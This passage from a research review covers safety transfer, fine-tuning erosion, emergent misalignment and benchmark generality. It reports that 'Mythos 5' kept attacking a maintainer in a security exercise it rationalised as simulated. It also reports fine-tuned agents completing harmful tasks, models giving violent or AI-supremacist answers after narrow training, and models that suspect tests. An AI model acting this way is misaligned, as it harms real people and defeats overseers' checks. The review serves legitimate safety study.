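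During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this false belief explained its actions. They replayed the task with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. At each stage, they let the model continue in some runs and asked it directly about the attack in others.

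Mythos 5's answers changed with the additions, but its behaviour stayed the same. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise's scope. With all 16, it still continued in every run. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people.

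The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the seven models showed a clear gap. The question may also draw the model's attention to something it wasn't considering. Among runs in which a model continued the attack, between 11% and 57% included any explicit reasoning about real harm, depending on the model. In many cases, then, the model probably had the knowledge to judge the act correctly but didn't use it while working, rather than weighing the harm and deciding to go ahead.

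An explicit prohibition had much more effect than the facts. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when the summary had only the 16 additions, but in just three of 25 when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack. Three is still too many, but the model usually obeyed a rule that it had failed to infer from the harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also found signs of motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's desired conclusion influenced how it treated the evidence. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many real programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the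 attack acceptable. When they questioned the model after every step of the replay, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

This pattern could come from training that rewards finishing tasks. If so, practice at difficult tasks would be working against safety training, much as one task interferes with another, and the problem would be more than a gap in that safety training. But the evidence is indirect. AISI didn't have detailed information about the training. Anthropic did, but it found no single root cause when it investigated similar reasoning in another incident.

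Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

The incident matters for judging the earlier successes because Anthropic already knew how to reduce misbehaviour in its blackmail dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had presumably received this kind of training too. The training may have helped in many situations, but it did not prevent a serious failure in a long technical task.

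### Differences between chat and agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give general reasons to expect a gap between what models say and what they do. They identify four differences between answering a question and working as an agent:

- **Inputs.** A question usually states the important facts in a few lines, while an agent has to find them among emails, files and other material.
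- **Outputs.** A model answering a question often chooses from a few options. An agent builds up its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them, so its behaviour depends on what happened earlier.
- **Processing.** The software around an agent may give it a memory and prompt it to plan, which changes how it reaches decisions.

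They argue that the same differences make it hard for chat-based safety training to produce safe agents. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out when given tools, though they acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary.

In all three training experiments, training based on conversation improved behaviour in at least some tests with tools, so the differences between chat and agents do not always block safety transfer. But those tests don't contain all four differences to the same degree. In the blackmail scenario, the agent reads a few emails that present the threat and the means of stopping it close together. Mythos 5, by contrast, had been working for a long time, had failed at other approaches, and received no clear sign that it faced an ethical decision.

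### Reasons, variety and distance from training

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. In their comparison of test-like examples, the version with ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour far more. The *SIGMA* experiments partly support this conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues cut their document down to the titles of its principles, misalignment fell less. But a document that expanded the principles into detailed rules worked about as well as one that explained the values behind them. Models may therefore need enough detail to apply a principle to a new case, whether that detail consists of reasons or rules.

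Safety training doesn't always need written reasons to transfer broadly. Jagadeesh and colleagues found broad transfer when they rewarded good responses without training the model to explain its values. Plain imitation of good actions has the weakest record, both in the blackmail dilemmas and in Slutzky and colleagues' experiments.

Variety helps, but the number of topics is a poor measure of it. Claude's original safety tasks covered many subjects and still left a gap, because hardly any included tools. Adding tools and longer instructions to the same requests helped, even though the topics didn't change. OpenAI's health conversations covered only one domain and improved behaviour in several others. Developers will probably gain more by varying how the model works, such as its tools, instructions and task length, than by writing the same kind of conversation about another subject.

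More examples of the same situations may add little. Zhang and colleagues generated between one and eight pairs of problems from each of 935 starting scenarios. The Agentic Misalignment rate was 9.8% with one pair per scenario, 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight. They didn't vary the number of starting scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether adding scenarios would have helped.

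The hardest question is how much the successful tests differed from the training. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data looks very different from the blackmail scenario, but both involve someone who could reach a goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise accept that tests of deception and cheating may share an element with training in truthfulness. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis, since they hoped to improve many kinds of behaviour by training a shared tendency.

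In *SIGMA*, the model improved most on the test that was most similar to its training. It was trained on ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour in the Agentic Misalignment dilemmas fell by 95%. On AgentHarm, where users ask for help with harmful tasks, the harm score fell by only 35%. Declining to blackmail someone probably also transfers more easily than the customer-records warnings, which change with the task.

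The Mythos 5 case was further from training in several ways, including the length of the task, the pressure of earlier failures and the lack of an obvious dilemma. To find out which matter, researchers could place the same ethical decision at the start of a task, after ten steps and after several hundred, with the relevant facts either stated together or scattered through the agent's files. If safe behaviour declined mainly with length, safety training would need to include long tasks. If it declined mainly when the facts were scattered, training would first need to teach agents to notice that a decision has an ethical side.

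## Whether safety survives later training on other tasks

Safe behaviour that carries over to new tasks may still fade when developers or their customers train the model for something else. Safety training can also make a model worse at its other tasks, which researchers call the safety tax. Both effects are changes relative to an earlier version of the same model, so they are closer to forgetting than to negative transfer.

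### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Early evidence came from chat models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a response got a 5, the most harmful score.

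| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety got worse in every case, though nobody intended it. Both models consistently weakened most on certain types of requests, including those involving malware or fraud.

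Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times its original level. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rate may have risen because the model forgot its safety training, or because training only on helpfulness upset the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

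### The same effect in agents

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found a similar problem in agents. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations to make eight agents. Three open models were each trained as a web-browsing agent and, separately, as a coding agent, and two commercial models were trained only as coding agents. They tested each agent on ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows results for seven of the eight agents, before and after fine-tuning.

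| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
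| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

The eighth, Llama's coding agent, also completed more harmful tasks (66%, up from 43%) and refused fewer. Hahm and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between capability and safety, but their numbers combine changes in ability with changes in willingness to do harm. An agent that can't use a website can't do much harm on it. On the 63 harmful web tasks, Qwen completed 27 more after fine-tuning even though it refused six more, so it had become more competent without becoming more willing. Llama's web agent and several of the coding agents, however, did lose most of their refusals.

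It is uncertain exactly how much safety Llama lost, because in another test in the paper the same fine-tuned web agent completed 76% of the harmful tasks and refused none. But fine-tuning doesn't seem to have erased the model's capacity to refuse. Its internal activity still distinguished harmful words from harmless ones, and strengthening the corresponding signal raised refusals from 0% to 95.9%. Choosing a suitable opening for the agent's responses also restored many refusals, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

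### Careful action after training for helpfulness

An agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this kind of safety with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without specifying the dose. In another, the user asks the agent to free up disk space without mentioning that some files are important. In a third, the user asks it to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be the most dangerous response.

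Plaut expected models to start out safe and lose that safety as they trained to be more helpful. But all 19 open-weight models he tested did poorly on safety from the start, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed the new dose. Plaut therefore had to train the safe behaviour first.

Plaut used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model pairs of responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The pairs came from 3,888 attempts by 27 models. Language-model evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut trained four open models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. He never used the same evaluator's scores to both train and test a model.

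To measure how much safety survived, he defined persistence as

P = (S_SH − S_H) / (S_S − S_H)

where S is the average safety score. The subscripts show the training: S for safety alone, H for helpfulness alone, and SH for safety followed by helpfulness. Suppose these three scores are S_S = 2.5, S_H = 1.3 and S_SH = 2.3. Persistence is then (2.3 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 1.3) = 0.83. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means that it left the model no safer than one trained only for helpfulness.

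Persistence is measured against the helpfulness-only model rather than the original model. If the original model in this example had scored 1.5 and been used as the baseline, safety training would have gained 1.0 points and 0.8 points would remain after the later training, for a persistence of 0.80. Plaut avoided using the original model as the baseline because its score depends on its developer's earlier choices.

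He calculated the persistence of helpfulness in the same way, using models trained for helpfulness first and safety second. The table gives results for a weaker and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point.

| Model | Safety, weaker penalty | Safety, stronger penalty | Helpfulness, weaker penalty | Helpfulness, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
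| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training, while almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training. The penalty doesn't explain the difference, because it applied in both stages, whichever came first.

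A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. If it hardly changed the models, they would end up close to the safety-only model whichever training came first. Safety persistence would be near 1 and helpfulness persistence near 0, which is roughly what Plaut found. He doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. The 84% is therefore good evidence that this helpfulness training did little damage to safety, but weaker evidence that stronger training would also do little damage.

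### Safe and helpful strategies that training missed

Across all of Plaut's training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). In the training data, by contrast, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some attempts scored well on both. The table shows typical scores for different kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
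|---|---|---|
| Refusing completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completing the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Offering clear options without acting | 3 | 2 |
| Gathering information, then acting safely | 3 | 3 |

After safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B asked the user to confirm the new dose instead of guessing. That raised its safety score from 1 to 3 and lowered its helpfulness score from 3 to 2. None of the trained models learned to be both safe and fully helpful, even when Plaut trained them on both goals at once.

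The way he selected pairs for this joint training may partly explain this result. He averaged each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. The highest possible average is 3, so the rejected attempt could average no more than 1. But a complete refusal that scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness averages 1.5, as does a fully helpful attempt that scores 0 for safety, so neither could be the rejected attempt. Therefore, no pair showed the model directly that gathering information first is better than either extreme.

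Plaut notes that joint training also had far fewer pairs than the other kinds, and that he tested only DPO, on one benchmark, with models well behind the best available. The correlation therefore doesn't show that safety and helpfulness must conflict.

### The safety tax

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax for reasoning models. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

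Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and there is a tax when Δ is negative. The idea is older than the name. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to a 2021 study of the "alignment tax". *Safety Tax* (2025) reports losses in both directions. Training models to reason made them less safe, and safety training then restored their safety but lowered their reasoning scores on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than the other dataset tested, but it also cost more reasoning accuracy.

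Safety training can severely impair an agent's ability to use tools. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18,749 examples that included both ordinary tool use and refusals of harmful requests. On their benchmark, the share of harmful requests that the agent handled safely rose from 44% to 91%. But its success rate fell from 64% to 17% on multi-step tool tasks and from 86% to 65% on a second tool benchmark.

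Sun and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse or avoid using tools. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on the ordinary examples alone. If those examples taught poor tool use, safety training would not have caused the loss.

The original model also became safer as a conversation went on. After 20 ordinary tasks, it handled 72.5% of harmful requests safely, while its success rose by 1.5 points on the multi-step tool tasks and fell by 3.2 on the second tool benchmark. The fine-tuned model's safety advantage shrank from 47 points at the start of a conversation to 14 after those 20 tasks. Tests that always begin with the harmful request may therefore exaggerate how much safety a developer gains in exchange for the capability lost to fine-tuning.

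Safety training doesn't always weaken a model's other abilities. In the OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues devoted 5% of RL training to conversations that rewarded good conduct. The resulting model did better than the standard one in software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%) and graduate-level science (76.2% against 71.5%). Their safety data was a small part of a broad mixture, whereas the trade-off in *Safety Tax* came from training for reasoning and safety in separate stages.

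### Harmful conduct that spreads

In the experiments so far, the later training tasks were themselves harmless. Training on a narrow kind of misconduct can have a different effect, called emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before the fine-tuning. In some answers it advised violence or argued that AIs should enslave people. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

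Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, extended the finding to a small model that accepts images. They trained it on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it about unrelated subjects. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average of these scores was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for questions with text alone.

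Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests may underestimate the damage. The warning is sensible, but all the training examples included images, so the image questions also resembled the training data more than the text-only questions did. Despite the paper's title, the model only answered questions and took no actions, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave.

Earlier safety training may limit the spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had already been through RL that rewarded good conduct, and the other had not yet. The table shows how far their scores fell, on scales where higher is better.

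| Evaluation | Fall without the RL | Fall with the RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at medicine, as intended, but the harm spread much less in the model that had been through RL. But this doesn't show that rewarding good conduct was responsible, because any long period of RL might make a model's behaviour harder to change. A fair test would also fine-tune the standard RL model. The researchers used that baseline in a related test, where prompts told the models to behave badly, and the model trained for good conduct again deteriorated less.

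### Interference or the wrong lesson

Emergent misalignment could be a form of interference, where learning to write flawed code damages the parts of the network responsible for safe behaviour, or it could be too much transfer, where the model learns a general lesson, such as "act like someone who doesn't care about harm", and applies it everywhere.

One of Betley and colleagues' control experiments favours the second explanation. They trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The misconduct didn't spread in the same way, though it should have if producing such code damaged safety by itself. The two cases differed in what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

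Refusals also suggest that the misalignment isn't ordinary forgetting. Models trained on flawed code usually still refused harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misconduct. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and found that average refusal rates changed by less than seven percentage points in every model. Misalignment hardly increased when they trained on the same prompts with good answers, although ordinary forgetting should have appeared there too.

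Other researchers have looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to internal features that represent misaligned characters, or personas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening such features in a well-behaved model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned, while adjusting them in a misaligned model brought its behaviour almost back to normal. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one domain, but that general misconduct fits the training data better and is more stable. A network trained to minimise its loss would therefore tend to learn general misconduct.

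*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects persona-based explanations and treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from data. Both accounts involve transfer, so the disagreement matters less here.

Some evidence does point to damage. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning made models less consistent when playing assigned characters, and that one model's internal representations of those characters became less varied. Vetter and colleagues also found that harmful training suppressed features related to safety. So harmful training may erode what a model has already learned as well as teach it the wrong lesson, but erosion doesn't explain why the apparent intent behind the same code matters so much.

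The size of the effect is also less certain than the first results implied. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once and then resist further harmful training, but this was largely due to differences in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this correction removes the apparent immunity but not the misalignment itself.

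If safety counts as a task, emergent misalignment lowers performance on it, but the usual remedies for interference between tasks would probably not help. One remedy is a larger network, which gives tasks more capacity, but emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. Changing what the training examples imply is more promising.

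### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from the kind of safety they measured. Training only on completed requests does nothing to reinforce refusal. Careful action overlaps more with helpfulness, since an agent that looks up the right dose is both safer and more useful. Plaut suggests this overlap may explain why safety persisted in his experiments. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a training method that covers both kinds of safety by teaching agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

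But the studies also differed in training method. Hahm et al. and Qi et al. used SFT, while Plaut used DPO. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL with checkable rewards improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five benchmarks. These benchmarks most likely covered refusals, which SFT tends to weaken. The result fits the earlier evidence that RL preserves existing skills better than SFT. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model both to refuse harmful requests and to act carefully, then train copies of it on the same tasks with either SFT or RL and measure how well each kind of safety persists.

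Continuing to train on the original safety examples, known as replay, also seems to help. In a small simulation, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports that networks without replay went from breaking a rule less than 1% of the time to breaking it 99.9% of the time after training began to reward only task completion. Networks with replay kept the behaviour they had learned. Qi and colleagues had less success with added safety data, but their examples came from another project rather than from the data that had originally made the models safe.

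The starting model also makes a large difference. Domingues and colleagues measured the rise in each kind of misconduct as a share of the room left for it to rise, so an increase from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, this share ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models. The lowest figure may not reflect robust safety, because the fine-tuning method could change only part of that model's unusual network. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which models received identical later training. A model whose pretraining included extra text about well-behaved AI was misaligned 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without that text.

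A model that behaves well after one update may still be made unsafe by the next. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model that has returned to behaving well can keep traces of its earlier misconduct that make a relapse easy. The same analysis implies that safety learned from narrow data is more likely to be lost than safety learned from varied data, so two models with equal safety scores may respond very differently to the same further training.

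## Why the number of tasks is a poor measure of generality

Developers often describe a generalist agent by the number of tasks it performs, as DeepMind did with Gato's 604. Negative transfer is one reason to doubt such a number, because the count includes tasks that the agent does worse than a specialist would. The count can also mislead when there is no negative transfer.

Gato's task count, 604, is the number of tasks it trained on. People may also take such a count to show how many tasks an agent does well, how different the tasks are, or how well it learns new ones. Counting the tasks it does well requires choosing a pass mark, judging how different they are requires a measure of overlap, and assessing how well it learns new ones requires testing it on tasks absent from its training. An agent could train on 600 similar video games, do well at all of them and still be slow to learn a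 card game.

### Splitting tasks and moving the pass mark

There is no standard way to divide work into tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time at editing spreadsheets, 78% at booking travel, 62% at fixing software and 45% at negotiating prices. Its developer then divides spreadsheet editing into ten tasks, one for each kind of spreadsheet, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time at each.

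| Pass mark | Tasks passed before the split, out of 4 | Tasks passed after the split, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 12 |
| 75% | 2 | 11 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |

The agent hasn't changed, but its average score rises from 70% to 87%. At the 90% pass mark, the share of tasks it passes rises from a quarter to more than three-quarters.

Real task counts can be just as sensitive to the pass mark. The number of Meta-World tasks Gato passes falls from 35 to three when the mark rises from 80% to 90% of its teacher's level. A pass mark can also hide negative transfer completely. If joint training lowers an agent's score on a task from 95% to 80% and the pass mark is 75%, the count stays the same.

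Benchmarks contain splits like the one in the example. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether language models can call software functions correctly, has separate categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that models' scores in these three categories had correlations of up to 0.84. They grouped the benchmark's 20 categories by how closely the scores correlated and found only seven distinct groups.

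### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao measure overlap with effective dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent differences between models a set of tests reveals. They start with a table of which models passed which tests, then subtract each test's average pass rate, so that a test doesn't stand out just for being easy or hard. A standard technique divides the remaining variation into uncorrelated axes. One axis might be overall ability, with models at the high end passing more of nearly every kind of test. If λᵢ is the share of the variance on axis i, then

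ED = 1 / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The effective dimensionality is 1 if one axis holds all the variance, and K if K axes hold equal shares. Suppose a suite has four tests with equal variance. Each model either passes the first three or fails all three, and the fourth is unrelated to them. Two axes then hold 75% and 25% of the variance, so the effective dimensionality is 1 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6.

Sha and Zhao report an effective dimensionality of 1.5 for BFCL, based on 1,000 test items and 109 models. One axis accounts for 81% of the variance. The square of 0.81 is 0.656, so the effective dimensionality can't exceed 1 / 0.656, or about 1.52, however the other axes divide the remaining 19%.

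There is a simpler formula for k tests that have equal variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair:

ED = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, covers 14 subjects, including biology and economics. Models' scores in different subjects have an average correlation of 0.95. The formula gives 1.10 for that correlation, and Sha and Zhao's own calculation gives 1.1. A model's rank in one subject therefore closely predicts its rank in the others.

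BigCodeBench, by contrast, has a single label, practical coding, but an effective dimensionality of 29. This figure comes from comparing individual coding problems, so the fair counterpart is MMLU-Pro's value for individual questions, 6.8, rather than 1.1.

The effective dimensionality of 29 is also too high to take literally. Pass-or-fail scoring roughly doubles the value, and chance differences raise it further. If 153 models passed or failed BigCodeBench's 1,140 problems at random, the effective dimensionality would be about 135. When Sha and Zhao compared the real results with randomly shuffled ones, only about eight or nine axes stood out from chance. When they divided the models into random halves, only the largest axis was clearly the same in both. Even so, BigCodeBench reveals more independent differences than BFCL does with its 20 categories, so counting labels can understate variety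 as well as overstate it.

Varying the subject matter of the problems had little effect on their effective dimensionality. It was about 18 for a sample of 100 BigCodeBench problems that all used one software library and 19 for a sample that drew on seven. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the variety to the logic of the problems, although the features they could measure, such as length and difficulty, explained only about a tenth of the variety.

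Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, applied a similar measure to models' scores on whole benchmarks.

| Suite | Benchmarks | All models | Top half by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Extended version of the same leaderboard | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Even a collection of 31 benchmarks that included coding, mathematics, agent tasks and writing had a value of only 7.1. For the top half of models in the 12-benchmark suite, seven benchmarks were enough to capture 90% of the variation in scores.

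Wang also split those 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, different models won the two sets. The leading models were nearly tied, though, so even a small difference between the sets could change the winner. The result is good evidence against calling any one of these models the best overall, but it doesn't show that their abilities differ much.

The paper's theorem puts an upper limit on how different two models with matching scores can be. With m benchmarks and an effective dimensionality of d, this limit shrinks roughly as m^(−1/(d−1)), so if d is 5, halving it takes 16 times as many benchmarks. But the paper's numerical estimates of the limit are too loose to be useful. For the 12-benchmark suite, Wang puts it at 27.6 units, although the theorem assumes that every model's abilities fit inside a ball of radius 7.3, where no two points can be more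 than 14.6 apart.

### Differences between models and skills within one

The main objection to using these figures to measure generality is that they describe how models differ, not how many skills any one model has. If every model can both add and translate, tests of those skills show no differences between models and contribute nothing to the effective dimensionality, although the skills are distinct. If larger models are better at both, the two tests may count as one dimension. The measure is undefined for a single agent, because there are no other models to compare it with.

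A low value is also compatible with real generality. Psychologists infer a general factor in human intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. MMLU-Pro's 1.1 could mean that all 14 subjects test the same narrow skill, or that whatever makes a model better at biology also makes it better at economics. Sha and Zhao interpret the 1.1 as a single ability to retrieve general knowledge, but the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

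A benchmark's effective dimensionality depends on which models one compares. BigCodeBench's value falls from 29 to 7 with ten models instead of 153. The values in Wang's table are higher for the top half of models than for the full set, because in the full set the gap between the many weak models and the strong ones accounts for most of the variation.

The correlation between two benchmarks can even change sign depending on which models are included. Among 188 models, many of them well known, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5. A negative correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that training for one task harms performance on the other. Stronger evidence would come from training the same model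 on one task with and without the other.

Adding a test always raises a task count, but it can lower effective dimensionality. Effective dimensionality rose by 24% when Sha and Zhao added part of a reasoning benchmark to the Open LLM Leaderboard's suite, but fell by 28% when they added part of MATH. A new test that mostly repeats the dominant axis increases that axis's share of the variance, so effective dimensionality reflects a suite's balance as well as its variety.

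The number of tasks also doesn't reflect how much each axis matters. In some BFCL categories, the model should recognise that none of the available functions suits the request. Scores in one of these categories correlated negatively with scores in most others, so models that were better at calling functions tended to be worse at recognising when not to call one. For an operator worried about unwanted actions, that difference may matter more than the axis that explains 81% of the variance.

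These limits make effective dimensionality more useful for judging a set of tests than for judging an agent. It can show that passing 20 tests is weaker evidence of generality than it seems, but not how general the agent is.

### Learning new tasks and doing many well

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that no list of known tasks, however long, can measure generality, because developers can "buy" skill at any known task by building in knowledge of it or adding training data. In an extreme case, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game with a good action for each, then handle any new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master the game, but it would be no better prepared for another game.

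A less extreme example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The definition also accounts for the range of tasks and how much they differ from what the system has already met. Suppose two agents do the same 100 tasks equally well, but one needed 10,000 demonstrations of each and the other needed ten. Their task counts are equal, but if they started with the same built-in knowledge, Chollet's definition strongly favours the agent that needed ten.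 He would measure this ability with tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

*On the Measure of a Model* defends a different view. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure generality, which they understand as breadth and reliability across tasks. They define a model's generality as its expected score on tasks drawn from some distribution Q:

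E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Model M's score on task t, written f_M(t), ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't take into account how the model acquired its skills. Models with higher scores on ARC, the benchmark Chollet designed, aren't always the ones that people prefer or that do best on practical tasks.

Under this definition, a task count can legitimately be used to judge how precise an estimated average is. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing n independent tasks instead of one reduces the error in the average by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks should give an estimate ten times as precise as a single task would. If the 100 tasks are ten variations on each of ten tasks, and the variations succeed or fail together, the estimate is only about 3.2 times as precise.

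They also recognise that two models with the same average can fail in very different ways, one only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. So they propose a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty. This measure makes sense only alongside the average, because on its own it can give a weaker model a higher score. A model that succeeds at every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond scores an eighth as much as one that stops at difficulty 1, because its successes are more spread out.

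Both views reject a fixed list of tasks as a measure of generality. Dhar and colleagues' average is more useful to an operator who knows roughly what work an agent will do. Learning efficiency matters more for judging how an agent might cope with unforeseen situations or how quickly it might pick up a dangerous skill. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary on Chollet's paper, questions whether intelligence is only skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

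Interference can reduce generality in either sense. Joint training can make the agent worse at its tasks, which lowers its average performance, and earlier training can make the next task harder to learn, as training on mathematics did for chat.

### The European Union's definition

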